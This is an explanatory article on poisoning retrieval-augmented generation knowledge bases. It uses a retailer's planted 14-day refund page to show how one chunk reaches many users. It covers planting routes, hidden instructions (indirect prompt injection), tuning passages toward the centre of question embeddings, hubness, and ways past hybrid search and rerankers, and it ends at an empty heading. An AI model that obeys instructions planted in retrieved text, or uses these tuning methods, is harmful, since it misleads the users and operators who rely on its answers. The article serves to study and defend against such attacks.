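# How one poisoned chunk in a RAG system reaches many users before it is detected

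## What happens when one chunk in a RAG system is poisoned?

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by fetching text from a stored collection, called its knowledge base, and giving that text to a language model along with the question. Companies use RAG for customer service, staff help desks and legal or medical reference work because it lets a model answer from current or private documents that were not in its training data. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined a retriever, the part that finds passages, with a generator, the part that writes the answer.

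A poisoned chunk is a stored passage that someone has planted or altered so that the system gives the answers they want. The language model and the users' questions stay the same, but the text the model reads before answering has changed, and its answers can only be as good as that text. Because all users draw on the same knowledge base, one poisoned chunk can distort the answers that many unconnected people receive, possibly for some time before anyone notices.

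### From document to answer

Suppose a retailer's assistant receives 2,000 questions a day. Customers have 30 days to return a purchase for a refund. Someone plants a page in the knowledge base that gives the limit as 14 days but is otherwise ordinary.

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) divides the work of a RAG system into an ingestion phase and a serving phase. Ingestion happens when a document arrives. To keep each entry small, the system first cuts the document into chunks, which are passages it stores and retrieves as single units. In one commercial product, described in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, chunks are 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or part of a word), and each repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before. With those settings, most sentences in a long document end up in two chunks, so a single false sentence may produce two poisoned chunks. The retailer's planted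 page is short enough to fit in one chunk.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores these lists in a searchable index. Some systems also index the words themselves and combine the two kinds of search.

The serving phase runs every time somebody asks a question. The system embeds the question and compares the result with the stored embeddings, commonly by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. If the question has embedding $u$ and the chunk has embedding $v$, the score is

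$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is at most 1. The system returns the $k$ chunks that score highest, a step that engineers call top-k retrieval. OpenAI's product returns up to 10 results by default and up to 50 on request. The system then places the retrieved chunks and the question in one prompt, and the language model writes its answer from that.

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, compress all of this into one line:

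$$a = G(q, R_k(q,K))$$

Here $q$ is the question, $K$ the knowledge base, $R_k$ the retrieval step, $G$ the language model and $a$ the answer. Anyone who can add a passage to $K$ may be able to change $a$ without changing $G$, $R_k$ or $q$. The similarity score does not prevent this, because it depends on what a chunk is about, regardless of who wrote it or whether it is true.

Matching by meaning also frees a chunk from the exact wording of a question. OpenAI's guide uses the question of when we went to the moon. A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 has no keyword overlap with it and still gets a semantic similarity of 65%, while a sentence about eating a moon cake has 40% keyword overlap and gets only 28%. In the same way, the retailer's planted page could come up for all of these:

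- "Can I get my money back on shoes I bought three weeks ago?"
- "How long do I have to return a present?"
- "This jacket doesn't fit. What are my options?"

The questions share almost no words, but each is close enough in meaning to a passage about refund limits that the system retrieves it. The first customer is within the real 30-day limit but outside the false one, so a wrong answer costs them the refund on a pair of shoes.

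### Who can write to a knowledge base

*TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, treats the typical knowledge base as open or semi-open, meaning that more than one party can add text to it. It also points out that an embedding search library such as FAISS does not track who owns a document or who may add one. The surrounding system has to enforce any rules about ownership or access.

Employees are the most obvious people who could add a poisoned chunk. Many companies keep internal documentation in a wiki such as Confluence, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a connector that copies Confluence content into a knowledge base. According to AWS's *Connect to Confluence for your knowledge base*, the connector handles comments and attachments as well as pages and blog posts. Unless the company filters out comments, an employee who can comment on a page may be able to add text that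 the assistant can retrieve.

If the retailer indexes old support tickets so that the assistant can draw on past cases, every customer who files a ticket adds text to the knowledge base. *RAG Poisoning*, a glossary entry from the vendor Pluto Security, lists support tickets among the usual sources for production systems, along with shared drives and uploaded PDFs.

Web pages are a third route. AWS's *Web Crawler* can start from a public site and follow links up to ten levels deep, although by default it stays on the same host and initial path. Anyone who can edit a page it crawls can supply a chunk. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives Wikipedia as an example and cites an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents.

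These routes stay open after the first import because the index keeps syncing with its sources. The Confluence connector picks up new, modified and deleted content at each sync, so a page that was accurate when somebody reviewed it can be changed later, and the change will enter the index. In September 2026, AWS extended automatic syncing to wikis that customers host on their own servers (*Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports Confluence Data Center*, 2026). Those customers previously had to build the import themselves.

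Syncing can also enlarge a document's audience. AWS's *Connect to Salesforce for your knowledge base* warns that all synchronised data becomes available to anyone with permission to retrieve from the knowledge base, including data that may be under access controls at the source. The warning is about confidentiality, but it also matters for poisoning, because a page that five colleagues could open at the source may now affect answers for everyone who uses the assistant.

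It is harder to say how open real knowledge bases are. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) contrasts the open web with the typical RAG corpus, whose sources the operator knows in advance and where write access is limited. *ToxicRAG* (2026) tests an attack that plants documents, but explicitly does not address whether any particular deployment would let the attacker plant them. If the retailer's assistant read only a dozen pages that two editors maintain, an outsider would need one of their accounts. The AWS documentation shows that the wider routes are standard product features, but it does not show how many companies leave them unguarded.

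An attacker who can add a document to the system needs little else. Zhurekbay and colleagues limit their attacker to a single document of at most 100 words. That attacker cannot query the system, read the other documents or see what other users ask, and does not know which model or retriever is in use. The attacker must know which question to target, but can guess without inside knowledge that a retailer's customers will ask about refunds. The system then retrieves the poisoned page when customers ask that question.

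### False statements and hidden instructions

The retailer's page contains a false statement, which the model repeats. A poisoned chunk can instead contain a hidden instruction that the model follows as if it came from the company. The instruction might make the assistant send customers to an outside website, no matter what they ask about refunds. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

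When the assistant reports the false 14-day refund limit, it is doing its job, which is to answer from the passages it receives. A model that disregarded retrieved text would be useless for looking up company policy. When the assistant obeys a command buried in a document, however, it has failed to distinguish text it should read from instructions it should follow. Developers can train or filter against that failure, but a filter that detects commands won't catch a false statement about refund periods.

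Zou and colleagues compared planted false statements with planted instructions on Natural Questions, a benchmark whose questions have answers in Wikipedia. The false statements produced the attacker's chosen answer for 97% of the target questions, and the instructions did so for 62%. The system also retrieved the instructions less often, which probably explains much of the gap. On a second benchmark, HotpotQA, the system retrieved nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, and the success rates were 99% for false statements and 93% for instructions. The models were of the PaLM 2 and GPT-4 generation, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would obey.

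*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 studies, including several in which the planted document carries commands. It still classes these attacks as knowledge poisoning because the attacker's first step is to get a document into the corpus. With or without commands, a planted document has no effect until the system retrieves it in response to a question.

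### Fan-out

A poisoned chunk stays in the index until someone removes or corrects it, and every user's questions run against that index. Xu and colleagues describe poisoned content as persisting across queries and sessions. A malicious prompt typed into a chat window, by contrast, ordinarily affects only that conversation. An attacker would have to get into a hundred conversations to mislead a hundred customers by prompt, but could mislead them all with one poisoned chunk.

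The fan-out of a poisoned chunk is the number of interactions it reaches, where an interaction is one question and the system's response. An interaction is exposed if the system retrieved the chunk and gave it to the model, and affected if the chunk also changed the answer or an action the system took. If the assistant tells the customer with the three-week-old shoes that the time for a refund has passed, that interaction is affected. Suppose the customer with the ill-fitting jacket is told about exchanging it for a larger size, and the answer doesn't mention a time limit. That interaction is exposed but not affected, because the planted page was in the prompt but didn't change the answer. An exposed interaction can also be unaffected because the same search returned the genuine policy page and the model relied on that instead.

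The retrieval rate, $r$, is the share of questions in a stated class that retrieve the chunk, and the adoption rate, $s$, is the share of exposed interactions that become affected. Out of $N$ questions in the class, about $rN$ are exposed and $rsN$ are affected. The class has to be stated because the same chunk can have a high $r$ among refund questions and a very low $r$ among all questions the assistant receives.

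A poisoned chunk reaches only the users whose questions retrieve it. A customer who asks about opening hours, for example, will most likely get an answer unaffected by the planted page. Pluto Security makes the same point and adds that a document matching common queries can have a broader effect than a narrowly targeted one. The number of poisoned documents is therefore a poor measure of an incident's size.

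### What PoisonedRAG measured

Zou and colleagues presented *PoisonedRAG* at USENIX Security in August 2025 and described it as the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG. The paper's 97% figure does not measure how far one planted text can spread.

The experiment used 100 target questions, in ten rounds of ten, and the researchers chose a wrong answer for each. For every question, they planted five texts supporting that answer in a knowledge base of 2,681,468 clean ones. The model received only the five texts that the system retrieved for each question, and on average about 96% of those were planted.

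The 97% is thus a share of target questions, each with five planted texts of its own. The experiment was not designed to measure fan-out, the number of different questions that retrieve a single text, and its attacker knew every target question in advance. Hu and colleagues found that even slight rewording of a question could halve the effect of existing attacks, and that splitting a long document can cut the planted text in two and weaken the attack further. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) added more correct texts close to each target question, and success rates fell sharply. A company whose refund policy appears correctly on a dozen pages is arguably closer to that test than to the original one.

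Later attacks have reduced the number of planted texts to one per target question. *DenialRAG* and *ToxicRAG* both work this way, which is closer to the retailer's case, but a *ToxicRAG* attack on $M$ questions still puts $M$ documents into the corpus.

Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a fixed list of known questions from attacks that aim at an aggregate effect over future questions, such as all those about one topic. They place *PoisonedRAG* in the first group. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 31 aim at an aggregate effect, a count that includes attempts to extract private data in bulk. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks, and only 1 of the 15 evaluation papers centres on them. The planted refund page belongs with the attacks on future questions, because its writer doesn't need to know how any particular customer will phrase the request.

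## Why does one chunk match so many different questions?

The retailer's planted page can be retrieved for questions about shoes, a present and a jacket because the embedding model turns all three questions into similar lists of numbers, so a passage that scores well for one usually scores fairly well for the others.

We can picture each embedding as an arrow with one coordinate for every number in the list. Embeddings usually have between a few hundred and several thousand coordinates, or dimensions, according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026).

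When $D$ is large, two random arrows in $D$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is close to 0, with a typical deviation of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions. A similarity of 0.8 between a question and a chunk is therefore very unlikely to be an accident. This holds only if the embeddings are spread widely across the available directions, and some embeddings aren't.

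### A chunk only has to make the list

Top-k retrieval doesn't require a chunk to be the best answer, or even an answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, write the requirement as a threshold. For a question $q$, a chunk $c$ enters the list if

$$\text{sim}(q,c) > t_k(q)$$

where $t_k(q)$ is the score of the $k$-th best chunk among all the others. In a top-10 search, the chunk in tenth place goes into the prompt just as the chunk in first place does.

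The threshold falls as $k$ grows. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of a RAG system and estimated the effect of each setting. Compared with retrieving two passages, retrieving three raised the chance of including a planted one by about 4 percentage points, and retrieving five raised it by about 9.

The threshold also depends on what else is in the knowledge base. To appear in the top 10 results, the planted page has to beat only the tenth-best genuine chunk. If the retailer has a single genuine page about refunds, that chunk might be about gift cards or delivery times. If a dozen genuine pages discuss refunds, the tenth-best chunk is much harder to beat. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) models this crowding, and in its model a document's chance of being the nearest one to a question falls exponentially as the region around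 it fills up.

Small differences in score can decide whether a chunk near the threshold is retrieved. Lopez Fune shows with synthetic data that the gap between the top scores tends to shrink as the number of dimensions grows, so a slight change in the question's embedding can reorder the results. Two customers who ask almost the same thing may therefore get different chunks. A poisoned chunk that scores well above the threshold avoids this problem, and whether one chunk can do that for all the questions depends on how their embeddings are arranged.

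### The centre of a set of questions

Take $n$ questions with embeddings $q_1,\dots,q_n$ and a chunk with embedding $c$, and scale every embedding to length 1. Cosine similarity is then just the dot product, and the chunk's average score over the questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\cdot c \;=\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Big)\cdot c \;=\; \bar q\cdot c$$

When scores are dot products, a chunk's average score over a set of questions equals its score against the average question embedding, $\bar q$. If the chunk's embedding has length 1, that score is $\|\bar q\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the embedding and $\bar q$. The score is largest when the angle is zero, so the chunk with the best average score points in the same direction as $\bar q$ and need not match any individual question.

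Ben-Tov and Sharif use this derivation to explain how one passage can match a whole class of questions. The result doesn't depend on the other documents, so an attacker who can't read the knowledge base can still use it. The attacker also doesn't need to see the questions customers will ask, because a sample of similar questions has roughly the same centre.

The best possible average score is $\|\bar q\|$, the length of the average question. Squaring it gives

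$$\|\bar q\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_i\cdot q_j$$

which is the average similarity between the questions themselves, counting each question's similarity of 1 with itself. If the questions are alike, a single chunk can score well on all of them. If they have little in common, no chunk can.

A high average does not guarantee a place on the list, however. Suppose a chunk needs a score of at least 0.8 to get in, whatever the question. A chunk that scores 0.75 on every question never gets in, while one that scores 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest gets in half the time, despite its lower average of 0.7. Ben-Tov and Sharif use the average because counting top-k appearances would require access to the corpus, and maximising that count is computationally hard in general. In their experiments, the average and the count rose together, as one would expect for questions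 on a single subject, where a central chunk gets similar scores on all of them.

The retailer's attacker doesn't have to calculate any of this. Refund questions differ in the item, the occasion and the customer's complaint, but they are all about refunds. A short page about refund limits covers little besides that shared subject, so its embedding should fall somewhere near the centre of the questions' embeddings. It may not be close enough to be retrieved, though. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that plain text on the right subject often failed to reach the top results in a large corpus, while text tuned towards the centre succeeded.

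### A worked example

Let $m$ be an arrow of length 1 that represents the subject of refunds. Let $u_1, u_2, u_3$ and so on represent what is particular to each question, such as the shoes, the present or the jacket. These are also of length 1, and all the arrows are perpendicular to one another. Each question is mostly about refunds, with a smaller part of its own:

$$q_i = 0.9\,m + 0.436\,u_i$$

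$q_i$ has length 1, because $0.9^2 + 0.436^2 \approx 1$. Any two different questions share only the $m$ part, so their similarity is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

A general chunk about refunds embedded exactly at $m$ would score 0.90 on every question. If the knowledge base also had a document for each question, with the same embedding as that question, each document would score 1 on its own question and 0.81 on all the others.

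| Chunk | Shoes question | Present question | Jacket question |
|---|---|---|---|
| General refund chunk | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Perfect match for shoes | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Perfect match for present | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Perfect match for jacket | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The general chunk ranks second when a question has a perfect match and first when it doesn't, so it is always in the top 3. In this model, $m$ is almost exactly the centre of the question set. With 100 questions, the true centre would have an average score of 0.901.

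Adding documents about other refund questions would leave the general chunk in second place, however many the retailer added, because each scores only 0.81 on this question. To push the general chunk out of a top-3 list, the retailer would need three chunks that score above 0.90 on this question. That would help explain why extra correct texts weakened the attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

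The genuine refund policy is also a general document, so it would be near $m$ too. The system will therefore often retrieve the true 30-day limit and the false 14-day limit together. We can't predict from their distance to $m$ which limit the model will use in its answer.

The general chunk has an advantage because a document about one question has a part specific to that question, which is useless for the others. This holds even if the exact numbers change, as they would with real questions and documents. Two questions about shoes share more than the subject of refunds, and few documents match a question perfectly.

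### One topic is easier than all topics

Suppose instead that the questions have nothing in common, so that all $n$ of them are perpendicular. If a chunk scores $s$ on every one, its squared length must be at least $ns^2$. Its length is 1, so

$$s \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A chunk that matches 100 unrelated questions equally well can score at most 0.1 on each. Among a million unrelated chunks pointing in random directions in 768 dimensions, the tenth-best would score about 0.15 on a given question by chance. The chunk built to match all 100 questions would score lower than that, and much lower than any relevant document.

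It is difficult for one chunk to cover even two topics. If a second group of questions, about opening hours, is built in the same way as the refund questions above, with a centre perpendicular to $m$, a chunk pointing halfway between the two centres scores $0.9/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.64, on every question in both groups. A document about a different refund question scores 0.81. Once the knowledge base holds a few documents on each topic, the halfway chunk ranks too low to be retrieved for either.

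A single chunk can match questions about one topic far more easily than questions about everything. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a handful of passages was often enough for questions about one concept, while a broad mixture of questions required many more passages and still gave weaker results. When they had several passages, they divided the questions into clusters and aimed one passage at the centre of each.

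By the same logic, an attacker who wanted to corrupt the retailer's answers about both refunds and opening hours would do better to plant two pages.

### Hubs that nobody planted

Some items turn up in far more searches than others, even without an attacker. The standard measure of this is k-occurrence, $N_k$, which *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) defines as the number of times a point appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other points in a data set. For a RAG system, the natural equivalent is the number of questions whose top-$k$ list includes a given chunk. A hub is an item with an unusually high count.

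Every question retrieves exactly $k$ items, so the counts add up to a fixed total. If one item appears more often than average, others must appear less often. *MINER* (2026), a paper on image search, ran 8,231 queries against 3,248 images and kept the top 10 results for each query. An even split would have given each image about 25 appearances, but the most popular image had 212, and 1.6% of the images never appeared.

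Radovanović and colleagues traced the imbalance to the number of dimensions. They generated 10,000 random points, found the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how often each point appeared as a neighbour. They then calculated the skewness of these counts, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution and grows when a few values are much larger than the rest. For uniformly distributed points and ordinary straight-line distance, skewness rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. Most of the 50 real data sets they examined were also skewed in the same direction. The hubs tended to lie near the centre of the data or, where the data formed clusters, near the centre of a cluster.

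The centre is a good position because it is closer to a typical point than another typical point is, by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. If $V$ is the average squared distance from a point to the centre, the average squared distance between two independent points is $2V$, because both deviate from the centre and the deviations add up. In three dimensions this hardly matters, since distances vary so much that every point has some neighbours closer than the centre. In hundreds of dimensions most distances are close to the average, and few neighbours are closer than the centre.

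Data sets are not usually full of extreme hubs, because very few points lie near the centre. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the region around the centre of stored text embeddings was almost empty, as were the centres of individual clusters. In small databases, a point placed at the overall centre would be the nearest neighbour of 99% of stored embeddings by straight-line distance. With 100,000 entries, the share fell to between 39% and 66%, depending on the embedding model. For points placed at the centres of clusters of about 100 entries, it stayed above 74% even by cosine distance. Embeddings of questions behaved in nearly the same way as those of documents.

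These figures agree with the contrast between one topic and all topics. Li and colleagues prove that if the embeddings form a single bell-shaped cloud, the overall centre should be the closest match for nearly every point, and they calculate that their condition holds for a million entries. The measured share at 100,000 is much lower, probably because real texts form many clusters. Their attack also inserts embeddings directly into the database. Someone who can only submit a document can't set its embedding directly, and may find no natural sentence whose embedding is at the centre.

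Hubs occur in ordinary text embeddings. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) found them in a widely used family of sentence-embedding models, where most texts were neighbours of few or no other texts. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 questions against 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions and passages, and retrieved the top 10 for each question. With one of the embedding methods it tested, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any top 10.

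The searches had only 69,800 places to fill, so at least 30% of the passages would not have appeared even if the places had been split evenly. But about 2,550 passages filled all the places, an average of 27 each.

If many customers ask about refunds, the genuine refund policy should come up often, so a high count doesn't prove a fault. It is stranger when an item appears for questions unrelated to it. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) found that in a collection of bird pictures, some natural hubs came up for as many as 100 queries, although such a hub was relevant to only 28 on average. In another image collection, a deliberately engineered hub ranked first for 21,136 queries, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scanner for such items, distinguishes hubs that come up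 for almost all queries from hubs confined to one subject. The retailer's planted page would be the confined kind.

Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) note in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* that researchers don't fully agree about what causes hubs. The paper proposes a correction that compares every item with a bank of sample queries and lowers the scores of items that resemble too many of them. *MINER* tried a related correction on its images. The share of images that never appeared fell from 1.6% to 0.4%, but the most popular image still came up 182 times, down from 212. Such corrections even out the distribution but don't necessarily remove the worst hub.

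### Embeddings in a narrow cone

The $1/\sqrt{n}$ limit assumes that unrelated questions have perpendicular embedding vectors. In some embedding models, all the vectors instead lie within a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts get high similarity scores.

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured the similarity between randomly chosen search questions and unrelated statements. It averaged 0.02 under the embedding model MiniLM and 0.69 under another, E5.

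To see what this does to the limit, suppose that every pair of unrelated texts has similarity $a$. Each embedding can then be split into a part that all texts share, $g$, and a part of its own:

$$q_i = \sqrt{a}\,g + \sqrt{1-a}\,v_i$$

where $g$ and all the $v_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A chunk placed at $g$ scores $\sqrt{a}$ on every question, however many there are. With $a = 0.69$ that is 0.83, compared with 0.1 for 100 perpendicular questions.

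The chunk's score of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks, because other documents' scores have risen too. An unrelated document now scores 0.69. The chunk at $g$ outscores all unrelated documents on every question, which it could not do in the perpendicular case. A relevant document can still outscore the chunk if the similarity between its own part and the question's own part is above $\sqrt{a}/(1+\sqrt{a})$. This threshold is about 0.45 here and never exceeds 0.5, however narrow the cone. Anisotropy therefore weakens the limit but doesn't remove it. A chunk in the middle of the cone is most dangerous for questions that the knowledge base covers poorly.

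In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. Across the models that use cosine similarity, those with more crowded embeddings tended to be more vulnerable. They present this as a correlation and leave its cause to later work.

Some models compare embeddings by dot product without scaling them to length 1. The limit then fails because doubling the length of a chunk's embedding doubles its score on every question, so a long enough embedding can rank first even when it points only roughly in the question's direction. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that dot-product models were generally more vulnerable, and that the passages they optimised against these models had unusually long embeddings. One such model, Contriever, was exceptionally easy to attack. Many earlier studies tested their attacks on Contriever, so their results may overstate the danger to other systems.

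### How chunk size and overlap change the match

The system embeds each chunk separately, so a document's embeddings depend on where the system cuts it. A large chunk that covers both refunds and delivery gets an embedding between the two subjects and loses some similarity to questions about either. A smaller chunk that covers only refunds can be closer to the centre of the refund questions. But if the chunk is too small, the cut may separate the false statement from the words that identify its subject. Overlap between chunks reduces that risk, because a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk may appear whole in the next.

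*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a planted document's score drops when the document is split into chunks, by dividing the best chunk's score by the whole document's score. For texts made with the *PoisonedRAG* method, the median ratio was 0.32 with 128-character chunks and roughly 0.7 with 512-character chunks.

In other experiments, chunking had almost no effect on retrieval. Pereira and colleagues compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, with overlaps of 64 and 100, and saw only minor differences in how often the system retrieved planted text. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) split its planted documents into 512-token chunks with a 128-token overlap, and the retrieval rate rose by 0.30 to 1.13 percentage points.

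The difference in units probably explains most of the disagreement. A chunk of 128 characters holds about 20 English words, whereas one of 512 tokens holds several paragraphs. According to *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, the default or recommended size is 500 tokens in Google Agent Search, 512 in Azure AI Search and 1,024 in Google's RAG Engine and LlamaIndex. A short planted page fits into one chunk under any of these settings, so splitting doesn't damage it. The losses that Nie and colleagues report matter more for long documents or systems with unusually small chunks.

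The order of chunking and embedding also matters. Most systems split the document first and embed each chunk separately. In late chunking, the model processes the whole document before the system divides the result, so the surrounding text influences each chunk's embedding. Nie and colleagues designed an attack to survive chunking, and at the smallest chunk size late chunking lowered its success by about 10 percentage points. Late chunking would help little against the retailer's planted page, which has no surrounding text to dilute it.

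### Adding keyword search

Many systems use hybrid search, which matches chunks to a question both by meaning, using embeddings, and by keywords. The keyword score typically comes from a formula called BM25, which scores a chunk higher for containing words from the question and gives more weight to rare words.

Reciprocal rank fusion is a common way to merge the embedding and keyword rankings. It scores each chunk by adding $1/(60+\text{rank})$ from each ranking. Suppose a general chunk comes second by embedding but 400th by keywords. Its total is $1/62 + 1/460$, or about 0.018. A chunk that comes tenth in both rankings gets $2/70$, or about 0.029, and ranks higher.

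Hybrid search could therefore reduce the number of questions that retrieve the planted refund page. The question about how long a customer has to return a present probably shares the word "return" with the page, but the question about a jacket that doesn't fit may contain none of the page's distinctive words. In that case, the page can match the question only through its embedding.

The measured effects depend heavily on how the attacker wrote the text. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested attacks that use a pair of documents tuned to the embedding model, and reports that a simple hybrid of BM25 and embedding search blocked all of them. Such documents can have the right embedding without containing the words people use in their questions. Pereira and colleagues instead began each planted passage with the question itself, and BM25 alone retrieved planted passages more often than embedding search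 did, by about 4 percentage points on average.

Repeating the question works on embeddings as well. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that this repetition explained most of the damage to BM25 rankings, and that planted text containing only the question appeared in the results every time with a small embedding model. But a passage that repeats one question is tied to that question's wording, at least in keyword search. To match many differently worded questions, a passage has to use the words they share, and ordinary writing about refunds already uses many of those words.

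### Adding a reranker

A reranker is a second model that processes the question together with each retrieved chunk, rescores the pair, and passes only the few highest-scoring chunks to the language model. Embedding search compares separately produced summaries of the question and the chunk, so it can match a question about refunds to a chunk about refunds that doesn't answer it. A reranker can compare individual words and phrases, and it tends to give higher scores to chunks that answer the question directly.

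Reranking works against a chunk whose only strength is a central position in the embedding space. Nie and colleagues tested three existing attacks on a system without chunking or reranking, and the attacks produced the wrong answer for 84% to 96% of target questions. Adding both steps lowered the range to 12% to 37%. Because the experiment added them together, the drop cannot be attributed to the reranker alone.

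Their own attack, tuned to both steps, still succeeded about 90% of the time. When they left the reranker out of the tuning, success against GPT-4o on one benchmark fell from 92% to 56%. When they tuned for embedding similarity alone, it fell to 14%. The reranker is evidently an obstacle, but an attacker who prepares for it can get past it.

An attacker with a simple false statement may not need much preparation. "Customers have 14 days to return a purchase" directly answers the question about returning a present, and a reranker can't detect that the number is wrong, so it would probably rank the planted page high. For the jacket question, it might rank a page about exchanges higher. Reranking is thus likely to remove the planted page from the results for loosely related questions and keep it for those where a customer most wants to know the time limit.

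## How wide a class of questions has one chunk been shown to reach?

In tests, a single planted passage has reached between 5% and almost 100% of the questions on one subject, depending mainly on the embedding model. When the questions had nothing in common, one passage reached none of them. Most of these tests tuned the passage to a known embedding model, which the retailer's attacker may be unable to do. Untuned passages did far worse, unless they supplied what the question asked for.

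A retrieval rate doesn't show how many questions one chunk reaches unless the number of planted passages is also known. If an attacker plants 100 passages and 90% of questions retrieve at least one of them, each passage may reach only about 1% of the questions.

### One question, then one subject

Ben-Tov and Sharif built an attack called GASLITE, which adds tuned text after a statement the attacker chooses. They tested it on nine embedding models, using the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO as the knowledge base. The attacker had a copy of the embedding model but could not read the knowledge base.

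The easiest task was to plant one passage for one known question. GASLITE's passage ranked first for every question tested, under all nine models. The attacker's statement alone never reached the top 10, because it was unrelated to the question. Copying the question after the statement brought it into the top 10 for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the model.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested whole classes of questions by choosing eight subjects, among them mortgages, vaccines and Harry Potter. For each subject, they used the questions that contained its name, which numbered between 116 and 494. The attacker saw half of these questions, and they measured success on the other half. For a broader test, they gave the attacker a sample of 25,000 mixed questions and measured success on about 7,000 others.

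The table shows the share of unseen questions that had at least one planted passage in the top 10.

| Embedding model | One passage, one subject | Ten passages, one subject | 100 passages, mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
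| mMPNet | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

The first column comes closest to measuring the fan-out of one chunk. The two Contriever models are outliers, and the other seven average 26%. MiniLM and aMPNet were the hardest to attack, and they were also the two most downloaded of the nine in August 2024. The lower rates may therefore be closer to what many real systems would show.

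Reach also varied by subject. Under MiniLM, the average across the eight subjects was 12%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so a single passage did well on some subjects and reached hardly anyone on others.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also report a higher figure, with one passage in the top 10 for more than 65% of Harry Potter questions under E5. They label these questions as unknown to the attacker, but they state in their appendix that the comparison used the questions the attacker already had. E5's 43% average on unseen questions is the safer number to use.

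Some popular unseen questions, such as the cost of a particular iPhone, had close matches in the attacker's sample. The researchers repeated the test on the 30% of unseen questions that were least like anything the attacker had seen. The attack succeeded less often, but the general pattern held.

Better tuning probably wouldn't raise these rates much. The tuning method does matter, since an older one reached only 0.2% to 28% of the questions with one passage. But the researchers also simulated a perfect attack by placing an embedding exactly at the centre of the sample questions, and with ten passages, GASLITE already achieved most of what the simulated attack did. The remaining failures are mostly due to the embedding model and the questions, although dividing the questions differently among the ten passages might do somewhat better.

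The nine models are fairly small and several years old. Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked three newer ones, two of them built on large language models. Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the average of the nine, and Stella was slightly more robust.

With ten passages, the attack reached more than half of the questions on six of the nine models. The nine extra passages helped most on models where the first had reached few questions. They increased the reach fivefold on aMPNet but less than doubled it on E5.

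At least one of the ten passages was in the top 100 for nearly every question, under every model. So if a system fetches 100 candidates for a reranker to choose from, they will almost always include a planted passage.

Suppose 200 of the retailer's 2,000 daily questions concern refunds. At the rates for the seven models other than Contriever, one tuned passage would reach between 10 and about 100 of them each day. The real number could be higher, because the retailer's knowledge base is far smaller than MS MARCO, so fewer passages would compete for the top 10. Refund questions are also probably more alike than questions containing the word "mortgage".

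Ben-Tov and Sharif ran one test on a small knowledge base, the seven Harry Potter novels. They loaded the novels into OpenWebUI, a chat application that answers questions from a user's own documents, and kept its default settings. They took ten passages they had tuned for the MS MARCO experiment and inserted them at random points in the first novel, without adapting them to the novels or the new questions. The application then split the text into chunks, which often combined a planted passage with part of the story.

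Of 20 questions about how the books portray Harry, 13 retrieved a planted passage in the top 3. OpenWebUI uses MiniLM by default, and with that model ten planted passages had reached the top 10 on MS MARCO for an average of only 38% of questions. The collection in the Harry test was smaller, which probably explains part of the difference. The questions also suited the attack, since they asked about Harry's character and the planted statement criticized it.

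### One rule among sixty

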